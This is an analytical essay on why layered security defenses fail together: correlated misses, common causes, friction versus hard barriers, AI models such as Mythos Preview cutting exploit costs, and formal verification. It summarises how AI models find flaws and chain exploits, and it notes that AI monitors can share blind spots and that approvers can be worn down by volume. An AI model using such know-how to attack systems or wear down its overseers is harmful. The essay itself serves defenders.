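AI can speed up the search for flaws without speeding up the repairs. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that one release of Mozilla's Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model had found. But across the organizations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for finding such flaws, fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities had a patch by the end of the initial evaluation. According to the Alliance, a typical repair in a company's data center takes about 60 days, while attackers take one to seven days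 to start using a newly disclosed flaw.

### Attackers who share

The logarithm in Lohn's condition depends on each attacker having to break every layer alone. Lohn argues that attackers would hesitate to share what they learn, because defenders who overheard would fix the broken layers. That is plausible for rival criminals, but much less so for one operator running thousands of AI agents, which can pool their results privately. The model also leaves out an advantage for the defender, which is that a patch or new password that stops one attacker also stops everyone else who relied on the same weakness.

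Lohn's earlier work shows what sharing could cost. In a simpler model from 2019, attackers keep breaking layers while the defender keeps finding and repairing them, and Lohn adds up the damage from all the attackers. To keep at least one layer standing, the defender needs:

n > N × (time to find and repair a broken layer) / (time to break one)

If a repair takes ten days and a break takes one, a defender needs more than ten layers against one attacker and more than 1,000 against 100. The number of layers needed now grows in proportion to the number of attackers, and Lohn calls this game of "whack-a-mole" untenable for an organization with many enemies. This result differs from the favorable one mainly in assuming that a layer broken by one attacker is broken for all of them.

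Criminals already share access, though not always knowledge. Mandiant reports that the median time between one group breaking in and handing its access to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The groups now arrange the handover in advance, so the second group starts past the layers the first has beaten. A defender who treats the initial break-in as a minor incident has almost no time to correct the mistake.

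### Practice out of sight

Two of Lohn's assumptions no longer hold when an attacker practices on a private copy. His failures don't alert the defender, and because nobody detects him, nobody repairs what he has learned to break. Practice doesn't make the layers less independent or force attackers to share methods, although a tested method is easy to pass on.

Suppose that 100,000 attackers face the 22 layers of the corrected example, and that each has practiced on copies of ten layers until he can get past those ten on the first live try. Only the other 12 layers can still catch him, so the expected number of breaches rises from 0.04 to 33. The defender's best alarms are therefore on whatever attackers can't copy.

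Majumdar and Chavan also model a race in which the attacker's search raises no alarm. Both sides look for the same flaw, and the attacker gets in if he finds it first. If he searches at rate A and the defender at rate D, this happens with probability A/(A + D), so an attacker who searches ten times as fast as the defender wins 91% of the time. If both search rates stay the same, faster repair after a break-in limits the damage but doesn't make the break-in less likely.

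Faster repair can still discourage an attacker by making success less valuable. In the model, the attacker gives up once the defender's search rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. That threshold is proportional to how much searching the attacker can buy per dollar. If searching becomes 100 times cheaper, the defender has to, for example, find flaws ten times faster and repair them ten times faster. By comparison, two more layers that each miss 10% of attempts would offset 100 times as many independent attempts on a live system.

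## Layers that fail together

Two extra layers offset a hundredfold rise in attempts only if each one stops 90% of the attacks that get past the others. Defenders often lack that figure, though they may know how often a layer misses attacks overall. Littlewood and Strigini found that published tests of intrusion detectors (programs that watch a network for signs of attack) often gave only a single average for each detector, which doesn't show which attacks it misses or whether the other layers miss the same ones.

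### Dependence and common cause

Suppose two layers each miss 10% of attacks. If they are independent, the second misses 10% of the attacks that get past the first, and the joint miss rate is 1%. If the second misses half of those attacks, the joint miss rate is 5%, and if it misses all of them, it adds nothing. Dependence can also help the defender. If the second layer misses only 2% of the attacks that get past the first, the joint miss rate is 0.2%, lower than the 1% under independence.

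Lohn's dependence factor, f, is 5 in the case where the second layer misses half. Lohn notes that dependence does the most harm to stacks of weak layers, because they need more layers and f applies to every layer after the first. Suppose f is 1.5 and the defender wants a joint miss rate of at most one in a million. If each layer misses 10% of attacks, the defender needs eight layers instead of the six that would be enough if the layers were independent. If each misses half, they need 47 instead of 20.

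Reliability engineers often use the beta-factor model, which divides each component's failures into two groups. A fraction, β, comes from a common cause that disables every component at once, and the rest strike each component separately. For n layers that each miss a share q of attacks:

joint miss rate ≈ βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ

If q and β are both 10%, two layers together miss about 1% + 0.81% = 1.81% of attacks. A third layer lowers this to 1.07%, but no number of layers can lower it below 1%.

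Common causes can defeat even careful engineering. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because a single mode of vibration affected every part of a triply redundant system. In a computer network, the common cause might be one administrator's password that opens every layer. Engineers can estimate β from past breakdowns and expect it to stay roughly the same. But an attacker who discovers a common cause will use it every time, so a β calculated from past attacks is a poor guide to future ones.

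### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson ran an experiment to test whether separate teams of programmers make independent mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without communicating, a computer runs all the versions, and a majority vote decides the output. Its advocates assumed the versions would fail independently, so a majority would almost never be wrong at the same time.

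Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia write nine versions of a program and students at the University of California, Irvine, write 18. Each version had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an approaching object. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work, and accepted a version only after it had passed 200 random tests. They used a different set of tests for each version so that testing wouldn't remove the same mistakes from every version. They then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

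The individual versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99% of inputs. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times the 126 or so expected if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight of the 27 versions failed.

A version's average failure rate can be far lower than its failure rate on inputs where another version fails. An Irvine version failed on 936 of the million inputs, or 0.09%, but it failed on all 323 inputs where a Virginia version failed. If their failures had been independent, the two would probably never have failed on the same input.

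Many of the shared mistakes came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second possibility. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers when rounding matters. Yet this mistake made two or more versions fail on the same input only eight times. Layers can share a flaw and still mostly fail on different occasions, so a defender has to test them together to find out how often they fail together.

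Knight and Leveson caution that their result comes from a single task and fairly short programs, and that it doesn't prove N-version programming useless. Some of its advocates attacked the experiment anyway, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answered that these critics had misdescribed the work. The experiment's own data provide a better defense of the method. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reports that groups of three versions, voting by majority, were on average ten times as reliable as single versions. But some groups did considerably worse than some single versions, so the good average doesn't guarantee that any particular group will be reliable.

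Cost long kept most people from trying N-version programming. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models now write programs cheaply. But the different versions can still make the same mistakes, and so can different AI monitors.

### Why separate teams fail on the same inputs

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs could fail together even if their programmers never communicated. They imagine all the programs that people might write for a task, and define the difficulty of an input, θ, as the share of those programs that would fail on it.

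For any one input, two programs chosen at random fail independently, so both fail with probability θ². For an input chosen at random, the chance that both fail is the average of θ² over all inputs. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. So:

chance that both fail = (average θ)² + variance of θ

The multiplication claim includes only the first term. It is correct only if the variance is zero, that is, if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee consider unlikely in most applications. They compare this to tossing two similar coins together under one of two conditions, chosen at random. Each coin lands tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under the other. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails (0.16 + 0.36)/2 = 26% of the time instead of 25%.

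The same reasoning applies to security if we replace inputs with attacks and programs with layers. Suppose half of all attacks are subtle and get past each layer 19% of the time, while the other half are crude and get past each layer 1% of the time. Each layer then misses 10% of attacks on average. Two layers together miss (0.19² + 0.01²)/2 = 1.81% of attacks, of which 1% is the product of the layers' average miss rates and 0.81% is the variance in miss rate across attacks.

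This happens even when the two layers are not connected, because an attack that gets past one layer is more likely to be hard to catch, as Littlewood and colleagues explain for programs and difficult inputs. Of 1,000 attacks, the first layer misses 95 subtle ones and five crude ones. The attacks that reach the second layer are therefore 95% subtle, and that layer misses 18.1% of them instead of 10%.

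Small variations in difficulty across inputs can have large effects when a design depends on very low failure rates. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the rest causes at most a tenth of programs to fail. If failures were independent, five versions voting by majority would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but with the assumed variation in difficulty, it takes 17 versions.

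### From the average attack to the best one

The 1.81% figure assumes that the attacker sends subtle and crude attacks in equal numbers. If he can tell them apart, he will send only subtle ones, and the two layers will both miss 0.19² = 3.61% of them. That is about twice the rate for the mixture and almost four times the product. The rate rises because every attack is now the kind the layers are worst at catching, even though the layers themselves haven't changed.

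In this example, the attacker can at most double his success rate, because half of the attacks were already subtle. He gains far more when the attacks that both layers tend to miss are rare. Suppose that one attack in 100 is of a kind that gets past each layer 90% of the time, and that each layer misses 9% of the others. In a test on randomly chosen attacks, each layer would miss 9.8% and the two together would miss 1.6%. That is somewhat worse than the product of their individual miss rates, but it might not alarm anyone. Yet the two layers together miss 81% of the rare attacks.

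The attacker doesn't have to know about the weakness in advance. If he picks attacks at random, he needs about 62 attempts on average to get past both layers, and about half of his successes will be with the rare kind. If he then tries variations on whatever worked, as automated search does, he will soon find that some of them succeed far more often than others. A person might give up after a dozen failures and never discover that the rare kind exists.

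Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, since attackers control how common each category is. A defender can then look for the category with the highest joint miss rate, which matters more than the average against an attacker who searches. This works only for categories the defender has thought of, and only if the attacks within a category are fairly similar. If the defender had put the rare kind of attack into a larger category, that category's average would have hidden its 81% miss rate.

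### A floor that more layers cannot lower

If an attack gets past each layer with probability θ, it gets past n independent layers with probability θⁿ. As n grows, this probability shrinks toward zero unless θ is 1. Attacks with θ = 1 form the layers' shared blind spot, and the joint miss rate cannot fall below their share of all attacks, however many layers of the same kind the defender adds.

Suppose that the blind spot contains 0.1% of attacks. Ten independent layers that each missed 10% would let through one attack in ten billion, but with this blind spot they let through at least one in a thousand. The chance that a thousand independent attempts include at least one success is:

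1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

With 5,000 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If layers are independent, adding six can offset a million-fold rise in attempts, but these layers fail together, so even a hundred more wouldn't help.

A defender who tests only two layers can't tell whether they have this problem. The table below compares three stacks in which every layer misses 10% of attacks on average. In the second stack, attacks vary in difficulty, as in the example of subtle and crude attacks. In the third, a tenth of each layer's misses have a common cause.

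| Number of layers | Independent layers | Subtle and crude attacks | Common cause (β = 10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 55 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 292 | 1 in 93 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 8,077 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 33 million | 1 in 100 |

With two layers, varying difficulty and a common cause give the same joint miss rate. With ten, the rate under a common cause is more than 300,000 times higher. Varying difficulty makes each new layer less useful than it would be if the multiplication claim were true, but a common cause soon makes new layers useless.

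The lowest achievable failure rate is higher when layers vote than when any one of them can block an attack. In a majority vote, adding versions can't help with inputs on which more than half of the population of possible versions would fail. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the failure rate levels off at five in a million for this reason. In others, adding versions beyond a certain number makes the system less reliable, because a larger vote is more likely to repeat the majority's mistake.

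Testing can reveal a high rate of joint misses but can't rule out a low one. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a thousand demands requires about 4,600 demands in a row without a failure. The number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the failure rate, so a joint miss rate of one in a million would take about 4.6 million. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software. Multiplying the layers' miss rates is most tempting in such cases because it appears to provide a figure that nobody could measure directly.

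Even millions of successful tests measure a defense's reliability only against the mix of attacks tested. Littlewood and colleagues note that, in general, software that is reliable for one group of users may fail often for another. An attacker who searches for weaknesses is the worst case among users.

### Choosing layers that differ

Since the trouble comes from attacks that are hard for every layer, an obvious remedy is to use layers that have trouble with different attacks. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs that teams write by different methods, so that an input can have one difficulty for method A and another for method B. The chance that both programs fail becomes:

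average θ for A × average θ for B + covariance

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Unlike a variance, it can be negative, so two different layers can do better than the multiplication claim predicts.

Suppose the first layer still misses 19% of subtle attacks and 1% of crude ones, while the second misses 1% of subtle attacks and 19% of crude ones. Each layer still misses 10% on average. Together they miss 0.19 × 0.01 = 0.19% of subtle attacks and the same share of crude ones, compared with the 1% predicted by multiplying their average miss rates. Searching for the better kind of attack doesn't help an attacker, because both kinds succeed equally often. Complementary layers therefore improve both the average case and the worst case, at least for these two kinds of attack.

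Littlewood and Strigini distinguish several ways to pursue such differences. A defender who keeps layers apart, for example by giving them separate power supplies or developers, can hope for independence at best. He can go further and force diversity by requiring different components or methods, even if he doesn't know exactly what the differences will achieve. If he knows which attacks each layer tends to miss, he can tailor the layers, making each one especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others. The two detectors that perform best individually may therefore not be the best pair.

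The value of diversity depends on the threat. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the Domain Name System, which helps computers find one another on the internet. The servers are in different places, so a flood or fire is unlikely to disable more than one. If each has its own strong password, breaking into all of them takes 13 times the effort of breaking into one, because the effort for each server adds to the total rather than multiplying it. If they all run software with the same flaw, breaking into all of them takes hardly more effort than breaking into one, however far apart they are.

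There is some evidence that different security products catch different attacks. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues describe submitting 1,599 malware samples, which decoy computers had collected over 178 days, to 32 antivirus products. They found significant gains from using more than one product. But the samples were attacks already in circulation. An attacker who could test new malware against the same products would look for samples that all of them miss, so the gains against that attacker could be much smaller.

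Adding diversity can also weaken a defense if the more diverse layer misses too many attacks. If two layers of the same type each miss 10% of attacks and jointly miss 1.81%, replacing one with a completely independent layer that misses 30% raises the joint miss rate to 3%. Littlewood and colleagues warn managers about this trade-off and add that the data needed to settle it are rarely available. They also doubt that anyone could currently justify assuming negative covariance in a real project. Littlewood and Miller calculated correlations for two sets of experimental programs. One was positive, and the other was negative but came from a rather contrived case.

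Knight and Leveson suggest a more direct remedy, which is to copy hardware engineers, who look for specific common causes of failure and change the design to remove them rather than rely on chance differences between designs. For a security stack, this could mean removing the password that opens every layer, or adding a layer that catches attacks in the blind spot. If the blind spot contains 0.1% of attacks, a new layer that stops half of those lowers the floor to 0.05%, even if it is mediocre against everything else.

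### When another layer makes things worse

The useless layers discussed so far cost money but do no other harm. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that redundancy can also reduce security. He was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when experts were urging the United States to post more guards at nuclear facilities.

An extra component can introduce a new common cause of failure. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008), which tests Sagan's argument by simulation, explains this with aircraft engines. An extra engine makes it less likely that all the engines will stop, but more likely that one will catch fire and destroy the plane. Suppose a plane can fly on one engine, and on each flight every engine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping and a one-in-a-million chance of catching fire. The risk of a crash is about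 1,000 in a million with one engine and three in a million with two. A third engine leaves the risk at about three in a million, and a fourth raises it to four. Adding guards at a nuclear site carries a similar risk, because any recruit might be an insider working for the attackers. Security software with wide permissions can also create this kind of danger, because a flaw in it can give an attacker a new way in.

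Sagan's other two mechanisms depend on how people behave. Guards may make less effort if they expect colleagues to cover for them, which Sagan calls social shirking. An organization may also overcompensate, taking more risks because it feels well protected.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agrees that guards affect one another, unlike independent technical components, but shows that the size of the effect depends heavily on the assumptions. In one of Sagan's illustrations, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards are then the best number, with a combined effectiveness of 84%, and six are useless. Bunn finds it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a percentage of what remains. If that percentage is 15%, the best number is five guards,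 who are together about 92% effective. If it is 5%, ten guards are almost 100% effective.

More guards can also make each guard more effective. Bunn reports that guards at some nuclear plants expected to be so outgunned in a terrorist attack that they would probably run, and they might stay if the force were larger. A larger force also makes it easier to have two people present wherever a single insider could cause a disaster. Bunn concludes that theory can't settle the question and recommends collecting data from exercises in which mock attackers try to break in.

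Ghaffarzadegan's simulation supports Sagan on insiders and partly on shirking, which made the guard force less efficient and the insider problem worse. Overcompensation alone didn't make security backfire, but it left the system more vulnerable to insiders. These results depend on the assumption that managers keep hiring guards without increasing their capacity to supervise them. Ghaffarzadegan also reports that Yellman thought Sagan had overemphasized the dangers of redundancy, and that Apostolakis doubted whether extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard can't necessarily do the whole job.

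Programs don't slack off when another program is checking the same thing, but the people who build and pay for automated layers can. Knight and Leveson report that some advocates of N-version programming thought each version could be less reliable than a single program would need to be, because voting would make up the difference. One suggested buying mail-order software from hobbyists. If three teams each rely on the other two layers and accept a miss rate of 10% instead of 1%, the joint miss rate rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, even if the layers are fully independent.

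## Obstacles that cost effort and obstacles that remove a possibility

Layers can also weaken together without sharing a flaw or missing the same attacks. If each layer protects mainly by making the attacker work, they all provide less protection when that work takes less effort.

A shop that keeps its cash in a box with forty screws relies on friction, since anyone with a screwdriver and enough time can open it. A shop that accepts only cards has no cash to steal, and a shop with a good safe keeps its cash behind a combination the thief doesn't know. The last two shops use hard barriers, which either remove a possibility or require a secret the attacker lacks, so more effort doesn't help him.

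In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (April 2026), Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic suggest reexamining defensive layers that "make exploitation tedious, rather than impossible", because language models running at large scale get through tedious steps quickly. They expect that protections based mainly on friction may become much weaker, and they name two hard barriers that remain important. Kernel address space layout randomization (KASLR) puts the kernel, the core of an operating system, at a random place in memory, so an attacker doesn't know where anything in it is. W^X ("write xor execute") prevents any part of memory from being both writable and executable, so an attacker can't simply write code there and run it.

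The passage doesn't specify which protections will weaken. It is a judgement by people who had watched the model work, and they didn't measure friction and hard barriers separately. In the same tests, the model failed to exploit any Linux kernel flaw remotely. The Cloud Security Alliance treats this as proof that defense in depth held, but nobody has reported which of the kernel's layers were responsible.

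### The price argument

The argument has three premises. Many layers are valuable because they take work to get past, automation reduces that work, and it does so for every such layer. If all three are true, the whole stack loses value at once, even if no two layers share a flaw.

Suppose a company has five layers of defense, and each takes an expert 200 hours to defeat. At $200 an hour, an attacker would pay $40,000 per layer, or $200,000 in total. If a machine can do the same work for a hundredth of the price, the attacker would pay $400 per layer, or $2,000 in total. The company would then need 500 layers to bring the total back to $200,000.

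Testing these layers for independence wouldn't reveal the problem. They could come from five different makers and miss entirely different attacks. Their only connection is that they all rely on the effort an attacker needs to get past them.

A price cut also changes who gets attacked. A $200,000 attack makes sense only against a target worth more than that, which excludes most small businesses, but many of them are worth attacking for $2,000. The number of attempts also rises, because an attacker with a budget of $1 million can afford 500 attacks instead of five.

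Some evidence supports the second premise. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview wrote exploits in hours that expert testers said would have taken them weeks. One exploit that combined several Linux flaws took less than a day and cost less than $2,000. But those flaws were already public and patched, the exploit needed a permission that most well-secured machines don't grant, and the experts only estimated how long they would have taken. The price of a successful run can also understate the cost of the search. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost almost $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

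The third premise is the weakest, because automation doesn't reduce all of an attacker's costs equally. If $20,000 of the original $200,000 pays for test devices or for time spent waiting for a victim to open an email, a hundredfold cut in the rest leaves a total of $21,800, about a ninth of the original cost. If automation can't help at all with one of the five layers, the attacker still pays $40,000 for that layer, plus $1,600 for the other four combined. Knowing which layer resists automation therefore tells a defender which one to protect and improve.

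### What complete exploit chains used to cost

Nobody publishes the price of defeating each layer, but bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws in their products, give some idea. In October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Apple doubled its top award to $2 million, for exploit chains that can do what mercenary spyware does. At $200 an hour, that would pay for 10,000 hours of expert work, or about five years for one person. Bonuses can raise the total above $5 million, including one for defeating Lockdown Mode, a setting that restricts some features for extra security.

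Apple pays less for partial attacks. Security Affairs' *Apple doubles maximum bug bounty to $2M for zero-click RCEs* lists up to $300,000 for escaping the sandbox of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, with one click from the victim, and $1 million for a wireless attack from nearby. The program now emphasizes complete chains over single flaws because real attacks usually combine several, according to MacRumors' *Apple Introduces $2M Bug Bounty for Spyware-Level Exploits* (2025). iClarified's *Apple Doubles Top Security Bounty to $2 Million to Combat Mercenary Spyware* reports Apple's claim that its protections have made working exploits harder and more expensive to develop.

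These figures are offers, which can differ greatly from the cost of the work. Since 2020, Apple has paid more than $35 million to over 800 researchers, an average of roughly $44,000 each, so awards in the millions are exceptional. *Evolution of Apple Security Bounty Program* lists Apple's offers of $1 million for broad unauthorized access to iCloud and $100,000 for completely bypassing Gatekeeper, which checks software before a Mac runs it. Apple says nobody has demonstrated either. An unclaimed reward may mean the barrier is sound, or that anyone who can break it can sell the method for more elsewhere.

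The top award is still a useful baseline because it suggests that Apple thought a complete chain was worth millions shortly before AI could write such exploits. If the price argument is right, successful claims should become more common until companies lower their awards or improve their barriers.

### Whether every barrier has a price

One objection to the distinction is that any barrier can be overcome with enough effort or money. A thief can drill into a safe, bribe the manager or try every combination. On this view, hard barriers differ from friction only in degree, and cheaper search will eventually overcome them too. The history of encryption gives the objection some support. People once considered the 56-bit keys of DES a hard barrier, but by 1996 van Oorschot and Wiener could estimate the cost of breaking even two of them.

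But some obstacles remain too expensive to overcome even after a large price cut. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a dollar buys a trillion guesses, trying them all costs 3.4 × 10²⁶ dollars. A hundredfold price cut reduces that to 3.4 × 10²⁴ dollars, which is still about 30 billion times the world's yearly economic output. The defender can cancel the cut by making the key seven bits longer, because each bit doubles the number of possible values. The company with five layers of friction would need 495 more layers to cancel the same cut.

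Some obstacles require something other than labor. Stealing a device from someone's pocket takes physical presence and a willingness to risk arrest, and better software does little to reduce either requirement. Other obstacles remove a possibility, so no amount of effort or risk will overcome them. If a shop's computer never holds card numbers, an attacker can't steal them from it, although he can look for another computer that does hold them.

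Looking for a way around a hard barrier also takes effort, and automation reduces that effort. So the reply is right about the barrier itself, but a system with one hard barrier and many ways around it can still lose most of its protection when searching becomes easy.

### Protections that are hard to classify

KASLR is on Anthropic's list of hard barriers, yet Mythos Preview got past it repeatedly. An attacker who doesn't know the secret layout has to guess, and a wrong guess usually crashes the machine. But another flaw may reveal the layout. Carlini and colleagues describe nearly a dozen cases in which the model chained two to four Linux flaws, using some of them to uncover the layout. They also found a case where the kernel deliberately disclosed an address that gave it away. KASLR therefore forces the attacker to find an extra flaw, which is getting easier to do. The extra step still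 makes KASLR worth having. FreeBSD doesn't randomize where its kernel sits, so the model could skip that step when it broke into a FreeBSD server.

Memory-safe programming languages remove a possibility more thoroughly. They prevent a program from reading or writing memory that it shouldn't touch, which rules out a large family of flaws. But most of them let programmers suspend the rules in certain places, and programs that deal directly with hardware have to do so. Mythos Preview found a flaw in one such place in a virtual machine monitor, the program that keeps a cloud company's customers apart on a shared computer. A malicious customer could easily use the flaw to crash the computer, though the model couldn't turn it into a working exploit. Languages like Rust label the places where the rules are suspended, so both defenders and attackers know where to concentrate their search.

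The main protection for an internal service that nobody advertises, such as a forgotten test server, is the effort it takes to find it and work out what it does. The Cloud Security Alliance writes that defenses no longer hold if they depend on the idea that "no attacker would bother", and warns that anyone running unusual or poorly documented systems should worry about attackers who pair AI with knowledge of those systems. Elze (2026), in *Mythos, Memory Loss, and the Part InfoSec Keeps Missing*, agrees that obscurity now protects less, but points out that an attacker must also be able to reach a flaw to use it. Disconnecting the server from networks that don't need it would remove paths to it rather than just make an attack take more effort.

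Rate limits only slow an attacker down, but automating the guesses doesn't help him because the defender sets the pace. Suppose an account has a six-digit code and allows ten guesses an hour. Trying all million codes would take more than 11 years, whether a person or a machine does the guessing. The attacker's best option is to guess at many accounts at once. With 1,000 accounts, he can make 10,000 guesses an hour and will get into one of them after about 100 hours on average. A limit on each account therefore protects an individual user much better than it protects the company, which also needs a limit on total guesses across all accounts.

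Requiring a person to approve risky actions can be a hard barrier if the system can't proceed without approval. In practice, its strength depends on how carefully the person checks each request. Someone who wrongly approves one bad request in 100 has a 63% chance of approving at least one of 100 such requests. Machines can write plausible requests quickly, while a person needs time to read each one. An approver can restore much of the protection by blocking anyone whose request looks malicious, so that the attacker can't keep trying.

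Hardware keys are small devices that prove who is logging in by using a secret designed never to leave the device. No amount of guessing will produce that secret, so the key itself is a hard barrier, but the website that checks it may not be. Carlini and colleagues report finding flaws that let people log in without a password or a two-factor code, which is a second proof of identity like the one a hardware key provides. An attacker doesn't need the secret if they find such a flaw, or if a company's help desk will replace a supposedly lost key for anyone who sounds convincing on the phone.

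### Formal verification as a barrier

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has some property, with a separate program called a proof checker confirming every step. It is the clearest way to remove a possibility from software because a proof can show that no attempt of a certain kind will succeed, while ordinary testing shows only that certain attempts failed.

Until recently, formal verification was far too expensive for most programs. The seL4 kernel took about two person-years to build and 20 to verify (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026, *Pre-QED*), and its proof had more than 20 times as many lines as the program (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*). At $200 an hour and 2,000 hours a year, 20 person-years cost $8 million. The hundredfold price cut that made the five layers of friction ineffective would bring this down to $80,000. Language models suit the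 work because people don't have to read the proof, and it doesn't matter how tedious it was to write as long as the checker accepts it and the theorem is the right one.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the largest attempt so far, a joint project with Theorem. Claude wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a program, across 123 open-source libraries. Each proof shows that the program finishes without a crash, memory error or failed internal check on every input under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the work took a few weeks. Claude also found hundreds of bugs, some triggered only by inputs of tens of megabytes that random testing is unlikely to reach. Where it found a bug, it patched the library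 and proved the same property for the corrected version.

The project took its theorems from existing fuzz tests, which feed random data to a library and watch for crashes. A program turned each test into a precise statement that the test would always pass, so Claude couldn't choose an easier statement. This matters because AI often gets statements wrong. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a tool that was given the deliberately false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The tool assumed that x was a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. The paper also cites an AI agent that wrote 89.5% of its mathematical statements in a form the computer accepted, but captured the intended meaning in only 60.5%.

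Using fuzz tests avoids that problem but makes the theorems narrow. Lim and colleagues point out that a fuzz test usually uses a library in one fixed way. They built a small library that is safe when a program reads from it once but reads past the end of its data when the program reads twice, which is a legitimate use. A proof based on the usual test would be correct even though the library has a serious flaw. Lim and colleagues have written broader tests for 29 libraries, meant to cover every legitimate use. These tests are harder to prove and have been released as open challenges.

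The proofs also apply to a simplified computer that runs single-threaded programs on RISC-V chips. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, quotes Anthropic acknowledging that "most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM". Zellic and V12 have since proved a security property for a program on x86, the usual design for PCs and servers. Their proof assumes, among other things, that the program runs on one specific processor and that nothing outside the program interferes with it.

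Anyone who relies on a proof about software must also trust the proof's description of the machine that runs it. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) reports that AI agents helped verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines, in 102 days. The project uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the description of the RISC-V processor that the proof used. A mistake in a processor description could be a common cause of failure, since it might undermine every proof that relies on that description.

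A proof that a program never crashes doesn't show that it does the right thing. For example, a login page that admits everyone may never crash. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) notes that such logic bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Some fuzz tests also check other properties, such as whether compressing and then decompressing a file returns the original, and in those cases the proof covers that property too. Where the proof covers only crashes, an attacker who can no longer crash the program will look for mistakes in what it permits.

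Proofs have these limits, but unlike friction, they won't weaken within their stated conditions if search becomes another hundred times cheaper. Defenders can also use cheaper labor to widen those conditions, although they have to redo the proofs when the software changes.

### How earlier waves of attack ended

Elze argues that changes in architecture ended several earlier waves of cheap, easily scaled attacks. Computers once came with many services open to the network, until firewalls on each machine became the default. Criminals later rented out kits that attacked browser plugins such as Java and Flash, and the industry eventually removed the plugins. Thieves also broke into retailers' systems and copied card numbers from the memory of payment terminals. Chip-and-PIN cards made stolen numbers harder to use in shops, and with encryption, the terminals often no longer held usable numbers.

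Each of these changes removed a possibility instead of making the attacker's work more tedious. The firewall closed a path, the industry deleted the plugin, and encryption kept the thief from reading the data. Elze concludes that the security industry "has been leaning on inefficiency more than it wants to admit", and expects the answer to AI to be another change of environment, with safer defaults and more memory-safe software, rather than just faster patching.

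Elze also credits a series of Windows protections that made exploits harder, less reliable and more expensive to write, so part of their effect was friction. His account is a practitioner's recollection and doesn't include counts of attacks before and after each change, so it can't show how much each one contributed. When browser and memory exploits became difficult, many attackers switched to malicious scripts and office documents, which use features that businesses couldn't easily turn off.

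## What tests of exploit chains show

Laboratory tests can help show whether layered protections multiply an attacker's work or only add to it. Researchers can have an AI model build exploits, record how far it gets, how long it takes and what it costs, and repeat the test with protections switched on or off. If protections multiply the work, each new one should make an exploit several times more expensive. If they only add to it, equally hard protections should each raise the cost by about the same amount.

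Human work on CVE-2023-6702 gives a rough baseline. This flaw was in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the programs in web pages. Lee and Brumley (2026) explain in *ExploitBench* that Google pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind, even if the flaw is already public. At $200 an hour, that would buy 50 hours of expert work, though a prize can be worth more or less than the labor behind it. A researcher wrote an exploit for the flaw, but the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, according to Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*. Lee and the researcher had privately discussed a more reliable approach and dismissed it as too complex. Anthropic's Mythos Preview later took that approach and produced an exploit that worked almost every time.

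### Five stages inside a browser

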